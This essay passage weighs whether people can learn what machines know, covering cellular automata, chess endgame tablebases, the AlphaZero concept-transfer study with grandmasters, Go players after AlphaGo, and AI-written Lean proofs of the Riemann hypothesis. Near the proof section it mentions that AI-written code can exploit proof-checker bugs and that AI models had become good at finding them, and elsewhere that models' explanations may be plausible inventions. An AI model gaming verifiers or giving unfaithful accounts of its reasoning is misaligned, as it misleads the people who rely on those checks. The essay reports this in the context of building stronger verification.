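Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, allow for such disguises. They call an automaton irreducible if every program that can find its *n*th row, for any *n*, must produce a series of intermediate results that correspond to the earlier rows. The definition also requires that a second program can turn each intermediate result into the actual row in much less time than an average step of the simulation takes. They prove that no program can find the *n*th row of such an automaton more than a constant factor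 faster than the best step-by-step simulation.

They did not prove that any particular system meets it. They list Rules 30 and 110 as candidates, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says that a proof for Rule 110 is still missing. Another of their candidates, the powers of 2 written in decimal, does have a shortcut. Squaring 2 four times gives 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, the sixteenth power, and skips most of the powers in between. A process can look irreducible just because people usually carry it out one step at a time.

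### Short descriptions that take a long time to use

The row that Rule 30 produces after a billion steps has about two billion cells, but it can be fully described in a few lines by giving the rule, the starting row and the number of steps. Its Kolmogorov complexity is low because that depends on the length of the shortest program that produces the row, not on how long the program runs.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed another measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time needed to produce something from a concise description of it. In *Complexity in the Universe* he points out that a long string of 0s is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A string of random digits has no concise description, but it is shallow too, because a program that contains the digits can print them immediately. Nobody has proved that the second million digits of pi are deep, but they may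 be, because the only short programs known to produce them have to do a lot of calculation first.

Bennett first considered defining depth as the running time of the shortest program, according to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016). His later versions also took slightly longer programs into account. This matters because a few extra lines can make a program much faster. Lessons are similar. Children who memorise the multiplication table have more to learn at first, but they no longer have to work out seven eights by repeated addition.

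Learning a million people's birth dates takes a long time, though using them afterwards takes almost none, so more memory would help. A person can learn Rule 30 in a minute, but using it may take a lifetime, and a faster computer would help with that.

Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility by depth, but decided against it because depth applies to a single result. The billionth cell in Rule 30's middle column is a 0 or a 1, and a program that already contains the answer can print it at once. Irreducibility concerns a method that has to work for every cell. Similarly, a teacher who has run the computation can tell a pupil the billionth cell, but that won't help the pupil find the next one.

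### Predicting the outline without the details

People often don't need to know the state of every cell in a cellular automaton. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that would describe cellular automata less precisely. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only some of the information about each block, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Physicists call this coarse-graining.

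Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. Viewed every three steps, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. A solid black stretch of ten blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps and disappears after 15 steps, whatever surrounds it. A pupil could learn this in a minute and make correct predictions about a pattern that otherwise looks unpredictable.

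They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but the result is less useful than that number suggests. Many of those rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse-grained rule can be as complicated as the original. They reduced Rule 110 to a trivial rule, but only by ignoring everything except the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. We can easily predict that the trillionth row won't contain it, but this tells us little about what that row will contain.

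Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain 16 cellular automaton rules, including Rule 30 and Rule 154. Rule 154's behaviour is fairly simple, so failing to coarse-grain a rule isn't good evidence that it is irreducible. They did not know whether the obstacle was the rules themselves or a lack of computing power.

Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if an irreducible process produced life or consciousness, people might be unable to understand it, because understanding something means being able to predict or at least anticipate how it will turn out. Rule 146, if it is irreducible, shows how people could understand part of such a process, but they can't choose which part. Knowing how the large black stretches shrink doesn't help someone who needs to know the colour of one particular cell.

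### Chess endings as a test case

Chess endings show how much people can learn in practice, because players have studied them for centuries and computers have solved many of them completely. The program that builds an endgame tablebase starts by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

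The program that generates chess tablebases is short, but its output for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, takes up about 18 terabytes even when compressed. By Landauer's estimate, that is roughly 250,000 times as much as someone could remember from forty years of study, so a player without a computer needs rules.

Some endings have such rules. With a king and rook against a lone king, a beginner can learn to drive the lone king to the edge of the board and checkmate it there. Perfect play takes at most 16 moves. The beginner will usually need more, but can still finish well within the fifty-move limit.

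Chess players also have a rule for telling whether a lone king can catch a pawn running to the far end of the board. They imagine a square with one side stretching from the pawn to the end of its path. If the king can step into the square on its next move, it catches the pawn. Like counting zeros for Rule 150, this replaces a step-by-step calculation with a single check, though it fails if other pieces get in the way.

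### Queen against rook

Players thought they had good rules for queen against rook too. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players at a New Jersey tournament who called the ending quite easy, then repeatedly failed to win it against Ken Thompson's database. Rubery explains that the ending seems easy in ordinary games because the defender usually doesn't know how to make it difficult.

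Walter Browne drew his first game against the database and won the second on the last permitted move. DavidMMIX recommends studying the final 16 moves of that win, in which Browne repeatedly used zugzwang, where a player would be safe if they could pass but any move makes things worse. In this queen-against-rook ending, the defender's rook and king are safest close together. If zugzwang forces the rook away from the king, the queen can often attack both at once and win the rook.

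A player who understands zugzwang can aim for a position like this one with the opponent to move. Players have also named some of the defender's best arrangements. In the "third-rank defence", which Rubery mentions, the rook stands on the third row from the edge and keeps the attacking king away. Neither idea is enough to find the best move in every position, but Browne won without playing perfectly.

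### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz concluded that a lone knight could draw against two bishops if the defender put the knight one square diagonally in from a corner, with the king beside it. Experts generally accepted this until 1983, when Thompson used a computer to show that the bishops nearly always win, though this can take up to 66 moves.

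Endgame specialists studied the computer's solution and found a plan in it. The bishops and king first force the defender out of the corner, then stop the defender from setting up the same formation in another corner, and finally trap the knight or give checkmate. This knowledge came from a machine and corrected a mistake that had lasted more than a century. But preventing the second formation takes a long series of precise bishop moves, which the plan doesn't include.

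### The longest forced wins

Some endings seem to offer even less to learn. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands them no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. One forced win with seven pieces on the board takes 549 moves.

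Krabbé was describing an impression, not the result of a teaching experiment. These positions are also the most extreme that computers found among billions, so others with the same pieces may be much easier to understand. Still, the longest wins seem to have no plan like the one for the two bishops.

| Ending | What players can learn as rules | What still needs calculation or a tablebase |
|---|---|---|
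| King and rook against king | A complete winning method | The fastest win |
| Queen against rook | Positions to aim for and defences to break down | The best move against a perfect defence |
| Two bishops against knight | The stages of the win | Many of the bishop moves between stages |
| The longest known wins | Very little so far | Almost every move |

The rules for the first three endings describe goals. A goal such as "force the knight out of the corner" covers many positions, much as a block in coarse-graining covers several cells, and a player may be able to reach it in several ways. Rules like this work best when the player has room for error, as in queen against rook. If only one move keeps the win at each point, the player needs to know that move, and a general goal is much less useful.

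Rules can also help a player win positions that would be drawn if both sides played perfectly. Rook and bishop against rook is usually such a draw, but the English grandmaster Keith Arkell has reportedly won it all 27 times he had the extra bishop. The defence is difficult, and he evidently knew how to set problems that human opponents couldn't solve.

### Signs that a shortcut exists

One of the best signs that a problem has a shortcut is good performance on new cases with very little calculation. A researcher could train a network on part of a tablebase and test it on the rest, letting it judge each position without looking ahead. The researcher should also try smaller networks. If accuracy improves only as the network approaches the size of the tablebase, the network is probably memorising positions.

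Looking at what the task requires can also help, since an engineer who needs only an average may be able to ignore most of the details. Experts' descriptions are also useful evidence if they divide a long process into stages and beginners who learn those stages do better on new cases.

Signs that there is no shortcut are harder to interpret. One is that performance drops sharply when a program has less time to calculate, but this may mean only that the program is badly designed. Another is that small changes have large effects. Condrey shows that in Rule 30 a change to one cell always spreads one cell to the right at each step, but the same is true of Rule 150, which has a very good shortcut.

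Results that look random are also weak evidence that a problem has no shortcut. Until the 1990s, people assumed that finding a particular digit of pi required finding all the earlier ones. According to Wolfram, Simon Plouffe discovered in 1995 that it didn't, although his method still takes work at least proportional to the digit's position.

The strongest sign that a problem has no shortcut is a proof that any shortcut would also solve other problems that theorists know or believe to be hard, as with Rule 110. But such proofs usually rule out only a shortcut that works in every case, and a learner may meet only the easier cases. For example, theorists have proved that the time needed to work out who wins at chess grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. The proof does not apply to an ordinary board, where a beginner can learn in an afternoon how to win with a king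 and rook against a lone king.

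## Teaching human players what game-playing AI knows

An endgame tablebase stores an answer for every position it covers, so it doesn't need to contain any general ideas. The chess program AlphaZero can't rely on stored answers, because it constantly has to play positions that have never occurred before. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the ideas behind its moves and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. All four were current or former world champions, so an idea that was new to them was probably new to human chess.

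### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which scores positions and suggests moves, with a search that uses the network to explore continuations and choose between them. Each layer of the network represents the position as a list of numbers called activations. In one late layer, the list has 16,384 entries.

Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea corresponds to what they call a concept vector, a set of weights with one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the idea. For the idea "give White's pieces more room", the score would rise as White's position became less cramped.

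To find the weights, they compared the line of moves that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had explored and rejected. If an idea explains the choice, positions along the chosen line should show more of it. For each concept, a computer solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> at every step t.

Here v is the list of weights, z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> is the same list for a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the concept vector uses only the necessary activations.

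Suppose a layer had just two activations, which were 5 and 2 after the chosen move and 3 and 2 after the rejected one. A positive weight on the first activation is enough to tell the moves apart. The second activation is the same either way, so the computer gives it a weight of zero. Setting both weights to zero would also satisfy the formula as written, so a usable version has to require the chosen move to score higher by some minimum amount.

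The problem is convex, so the computer can't get stuck on a solution that is only better than its near neighbours. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off one or more moves later, because each extra comparison rules out some sets of weights that fit by accident.

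The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% against the weaker one. The ideas that distinguished the two versions had probably emerged late in training, when AlphaZero already played extremely well.

### What the filters removed

Many of the resulting vectors probably represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers checked whether another network could learn each concept. They collected positions that illustrated it and picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained the earlier version to copy the final version's preferences in some of these positions, then tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's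 games, which helped much less.

This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

For the novelty filter, the researchers reconstructed each concept's vector from two sets of building blocks, one derived from AlphaZero's games and the other from grandmasters' games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's blocks gave the more accurate reconstruction, however many blocks the researchers used. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways and the human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer.

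The evidence that people lacked the ideas is indirect. AlphaZero's network trained on its own games, so it may distinguish more finely among them than among human games. Grandmasters may also know an idea but avoid it because its consequences are too hard to calculate during a game.

The teachability filter matters more for judging whether superhuman knowledge can be passed on, because it discarded almost all the concepts before any person saw them. Some of those concepts may have been valuable but hard to learn from examples, so we can't estimate from the study what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. People may still be unable to learn a concept that passed the filter, because the earlier version of AlphaZero shared much more of the final version's internal structure than any grandmaster does.

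### What the grandmasters studied

In one puzzle, White has a queen and rooks lined up against a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way to keep White's advantage.

In another example, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour seems pointless until several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, but would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

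Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in all. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first and last phases took two hours each and the second took one. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

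| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44% (7 out of 16), which would make the total 24 of 52. The missing puzzle makes little difference.

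### How much the scores prove

All four grandmasters improved. If the lesson had no effect and each puzzle were an independent trial, a difference in the totals this large would occur about 3% of the time. But much of the evidence comes from the first grandmaster, who started at zero. The other three went from 13 of 40 puzzles to 19 of 39, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

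Schut and colleagues also report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far luck would typically move the average. The reported value looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Any whole-number changes that fit those results give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

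The study also had no control group of grandmasters, although it did compare networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answer tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. Learning only to distrust the obvious move might improve a player's score on these puzzles but hurt their results in a tournament.

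Grandmasters got credit for a puzzle only if they chose AlphaZero's move, even if their reasoning was wrong. A different move that was nearly as good got no credit. A rise in the score therefore shows closer agreement with AlphaZero, which usually but not always means better chess.

### Concepts that the grandmasters did not learn

On five of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did no better after the lesson, and on two of those they did worse. Schut and colleagues mention possible explanations including harder puzzles in the final test and players who overthought them, so these results may not mean that the concepts are too alien for people to learn.

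Luck alone could explain all five. Suppose that every concept was equally teachable, and that each lesson raised the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, the score would not rise on about 38% of concepts. That is about five of the 13, and the score would fall on about two of those five, as it did in the study. So the study gives no good reason to call any particular concept unteachable. Its individual successes are equally hard to interpret, such as a grandmaster's improvement from zero to two out of four on one concept.

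The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" but also "not natural", and one wrote that a puzzle was "very complicated". Schut and colleagues also found it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept had in common. They suggest that one concept involves using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of White's pieces, but admit that this description may miss much of it. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples.

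The grandmasters may have been able to learn AlphaZero's concepts because these are partly made of familiar ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contained many human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found less overlap in the deeper layers of a different network of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. The contents of deep layers may still be teachable, because the concepts the grandmasters studied also came from late layers of AlphaZero.

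### Move 37

Go players have had years to learn from machines. AlphaGo won its 2016 match against Lee Sedol by four games to one. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing move 37 of the second game at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying. He had believed that AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

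Schut and colleagues treat move 37 as a prominent example of something that only a machine knew. The engineers' estimate shows how unusual the move was among human players at the time, but not how hard such moves are to learn, since a good idea can be rare because nobody has thought of it. Better evidence of that comes from how professionals played afterwards.

### Did professional Go players improve?

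*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move would win 60% of the time and the player's move 57%, the player lost 3 percentage points.

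The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The analysis behind this finding compared players with their own earlier play, so a new generation of stronger players can't fully explain the rise.

Shin and colleagues also identified the move in each game where the sequence first departed from every earlier game in their records. These novel moves began to appear sooner, so players were abandoning known openings earlier. Before superhuman AI, a novel move lowered a player's estimated chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, but afterwards the difference was only about 0.09.

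Other moves improved by about 0.6 points on average. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player, argues in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that the same data show only a minimal effect on human play. The gain per move is small, but a player makes 30 of a game's first 60 moves, so improving each by 0.6 points would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved.

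The timing strongly suggests that AI caused the improvement, but there was no comparison group of professionals without access to it. Some players may also have cheated. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) mentions reports of professionals secretly using AI, particularly when matches moved online during the pandemic. The improvement began well before the pandemic, so cheating can explain at most part of it.

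### Memorised openings or better judgement?

A professional who memorised the openings KataGo plays most often would score well on this measure without understanding them. Shin and colleagues used several methods to look for signs of better judgement.

They first set aside the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had also improved, which would not have happened if players were only reciting KataGo's moves. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Finally, players had become better at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

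These results make it unlikely that players were only reciting memorised moves, but they don't rule out memory as the main cause. Go openings usually develop in the four corners of the board, and players learn standard sequences for a single corner. The whole-board position may therefore be new by move 21 while one corner still follows a memorised sequence. Professionals can also study the best replies to an opponent's common mistakes. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, which the player could also have memorised.

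Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 professional moves and found the largest improvement early in the game, along with closer agreement with AI's suggestions. Memorised openings would produce this pattern, but so would better judgement, because the early game is where general judgement matters most and calculation helps least.

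Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and conclude in *The dual edges of AI* that AI advanced players' knowledge while reducing its diversity. Diversity could have fallen even as novel moves increased if players left the old openings sooner but then drew on the same new ideas.

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, a head start that makes up for a difference in strength. The Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reports in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that he studies with AI for more than ten hours a day and matches its suggestions on 37.5% of his moves, compared with an average of 28.5%. He hadn't expected KataGo's third move, and he said afterwards that it had made all his preparation worthless.

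According to the newspaper, he still made no mistakes in the opening, though his lead slowly shrank. He then made a small mistake at move 90, which KataGo exploited to win. If that account is right, he could play well without his memorised lines, but not well enough to keep his head start. One defeat is weak evidence of what people can achieve, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a more encouraging result for human players.

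### New words for machine concepts

Go professionals and the four grandmasters learned mostly from moves. A coach could teach a machine's idea more easily if it had a name. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has argued that people and machines need a shared language, and that existing words are a poor basis for it. A player who hears that AlphaZero values "space" will assume the word has the same meaning as in chess books, and may overlook how AlphaZero's version differs.

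In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Kim and colleagues therefore propose coining new words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers can add a new word to the model's vocabulary, give examples of what it should stand for, and adjust only that word's numbers until the model uses it correctly. People could use such words to give a model precise instructions and to name concepts found inside it.

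*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a new word to make a model answer in one sentence, then asked the model what the word meant. The model offered "lack" as a synonym. This makes little sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the answers became much shorter.

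The experiment shows that a model's description of a concept can be accurate for the model but useless to a person, and that a person can still learn what the word for that concept does by trying it out. But everyone already understands one-sentence answers, so the researchers could recognise the concept as soon as they saw its effect. A concept that no human had ever had would be much harder to recognise.

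A new word for AlphaZero's bishop detour would let players discuss it and collect examples. But it would improve their play only if the examples had something in common that people could learn to see, and it is still uncertain whether this is true of AlphaZero's concepts.

### Letting the learner ask questions

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines but couldn't test their own against it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see how AlphaZero responds. The grandmaster who put the bishop straight on its central square could then have played on, tried the queen sacrifice and seen it fail because Black's pawn hadn't moved. This would have shown why the detour mattered, which may not be clear from the correct line alone.

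Go players already study by exploring the choices of strong programs, which have been free to use since 2017 and have interfaces for this purpose. Professional play may therefore have improved partly through this exploration as well as through copying the programs' moves, but records of moves don't show how much each contributed.

When a program gives only moves, the player has to work out the reasons for them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that game-playing models can now explain their moves in English, and suggests that this could speed up human learning. But the explanations may be plausible inventions, like the language model's account of how it added 36 and 59. The player can partly guard against this by changing whatever was given as the decisive factor and checking whether the model still plays the move.

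An experiment could compare these ways of teaching by giving every player the same concepts and study time. One group would see fixed lines of play, as the grandmasters did. A second could also try their own moves against the program, and a third could do both and ask the program for reasons. The experiment should include some concepts that the teachability filter had rejected. If players learned those by asking questions, the filter must have discarded knowledge that people could use.

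## Shortening the computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof, unlike a list of chess moves, consists of reasons, so someone who could follow all of it should be able to learn why the theorem is true. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he published on 20 November 2026. But at about 17 million lines, it was far too long for anyone to follow. Five days later, a colleague released a version of 76,000 lines.

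The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers, meaning numbers with a real and an imaginary part. In this form, the hypothesis is that every input that makes the function zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½.

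### What the checkers established

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof relies only on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users have built.

Lean can accept code that doesn't prove what its author says it does, either because the code proves a slightly different theorem or because it exploits a bug in the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, therefore recommends extra tests for code written by AI. The communities ran these tests, using two separate tools to confirm that the theorem was the one in Mathlib, which experts had already examined, and several checkers written by different people.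 One of these was a new checker that Breitner built with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. He built it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year, as he recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

A person who wants to trust the result needs to read only the twenty or so lines that state the theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them, because no checker can test whether they mean what mathematicians intend. For example, a version that didn't exclude −2 would be false, since the zeta function is zero there. But the lines contain none of the argument, so someone could verify the result without learning anything about why it is true.

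### Why deleting unused code saved so little

Volunteers quickly started a project to shrink the proof by removing everything the final theorems didn't use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this approach could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

The proof had very few unused parts to remove. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file. The final argument makes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that were not yet in Mathlib. But a proof can use every line and still be much longer than necessary if it takes an indirect route, and removing unused code won't fix that.

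Failing to shorten an explanation doesn't prove that no shorter one exists, so it would have been premature to conclude at that point that the proof needed about 16 million lines.

### How the rewrite worked

Luke Sernau produced the shorter version with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, which wrote all the code. According to Sernau's brief description, reported by Jay, they replaced each definition with its full meaning, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. They looked for simplifications in that argument, then packed the result back into definitions.

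Suppose one file proves that every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 4, another proves that every multiple of 4 is even, and a third uses both to show that multiples of 12 are even. Each file looks fine by itself, but with all three side by side, it is obvious that the detour through 4 was unnecessary, because 12 is twice 6.

Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Sernau's example was removing material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of 1 that was open when the first proof appeared. The shorter text is therefore partly a different explanation of the same theorem. Someone who learned it would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true but not exactly how the first proof established it. Similarly, Rudin's short list of rules predicts arrests without explaining COMPAS.

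In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked both the original and the compact edition. The statements of the five theorems are identical in both, and six checkers accepted the compact one. Sernau also released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with more documentation and a reader's guide.

The size of the reduction depends on what counts as a line. Sernau compared 76,000 lines with about 15 million, a factor of roughly 200. With comments and blank lines, the compact edition has 113,000 lines against the original's 17.4 million, a factor of about 150. The compact edition also compiles faster, so the change isn't just a matter of fitting more onto each line. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, whereas the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary one.

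It may not be the shortest version either. A developer who posts as jychang told Sernau that their own version, written with an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription, had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would take 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30% might have been the hardest.

The proof always had low Kolmogorov complexity, because a small program could run Lean's checker on every possible text in order until it found a proof of the hypothesis, though in practice that program would never finish.

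### How long each version would take to read

Jay quotes an estimate, based on 14.7 million lines of code, that the original would fill 250,000 pages as an ordinary mathematical paper. That is about 59 lines of code to a page, so someone who spent a minute on each line would take about an hour per page. This would be fast for unfamiliar mathematics, but it allows a comparison with the roughly 2,000 hours a full-time reader has in a year.

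| Version | Lines | Hours at one line a minute | Years of full-time reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 283,000 | 142 |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 1,270 | 0.6 |

The original proof would take one person more than three careers to read. Even the 6.6% that contains the final argument would take about nine years, if that part also makes up 6.6% of the lines. The compact edition would take less than eight months, so five days of shortening made the proof manageable for one person.

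The table may make the compact edition look better than it is, because its writers aimed for the fewest lines, and dense lines take longer to understand. If each line of the compact edition took more than four times as long to understand as a line of the readable edition, the readable edition would take less time overall, even though it is longer.

### Fermat's last theorem as a comparison

Fermat's last theorem is a useful case for learning how long a computer proof is when people already understand the argument. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Other number theorists have since studied and simplified it.

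In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and says that about 2.5 million of the lines are automatically generated boilerplate.

Reading this proof at a minute a line would take 108 years of full-time work. At 59 lines to a page, it would fill about 220,000 pages, 1,700 times the length of Wiles's proof. Yet experts had understood the argument for about thirty years. The length of a first computer proof is very poor evidence of how much a person has to learn.

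Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. A Lean proof must include the obvious steps that a human author skips. Wiles could also cite centuries of published work, whereas people have translated only a small part of mathematics into Lean, so Claude had to prove much of the background itself. Because Wiles's 129 pages rely on that published work, they too underestimate how much a reader has to learn. Someone starting from school mathematics would need years of study before they could read the first page.

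The comparison doesn't show that the Riemann proof has a version as short as Wiles's. Claude's proof of Fermat's theorem followed an argument people had invented, so it was certain to have a version people could understand. Nobody had such an argument for the Riemann hypothesis. Finding a 129-page one might take another discovery, or might be impossible.

### The four-colour theorem

The computer proof of the four-colour theorem is an older example of how shortening can stall. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by considering the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that any map containing it could be coloured with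 four colours if all smaller maps could, so there can be no smallest map that needs a fifth.

Two decades after the first computer proof of the four colour theorem, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list of arrangements to 633, which was still far too many to check by hand. The largest arrangements have a ring of 14 countries around them, and such a ring can be coloured in 199,291 essentially different ways. Someone who considered one a minute, 40 hours a week, would spend more than a year and a half on a single arrangement. In 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole proof, which removed most remaining doubts about its correctness but didn't make it any easier to do without a computer.

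A student can learn the plan of this proof in an afternoon. But nobody seems able to explain why all 633 cases work out, beyond saying that a computer tried them. People therefore understand the theorem only in part, just as players can learn the stages of an endgame but not every move.

Most of the Riemann proof seems to be varied mathematics rather than one routine check repeated hundreds of times. This gives people more to learn but also more chances to find a better route. That may be why the proof shrank by a factor of about 200 in five days, while the list of map arrangements shrank by a factor of three in twenty years. Sernau's use of Claude also helped.

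### What mathematicians understood by early December

The outline of the proof was clear almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the hard part is establishing an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. A zero of the zeta function with real part above ½ would contradict this bound, and a known symmetry then rules out the corresponding zeros below ½. Mathematicians already understood these last two steps well, so almost everything new is in the proof of the bound.

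In the announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length, Alpöge also described one of the main ideas. To deal with a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. If X is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts. Alpöge expected this one sentence to astonish other mathematicians, and it may well have, though only those who already knew what a theta lift was.

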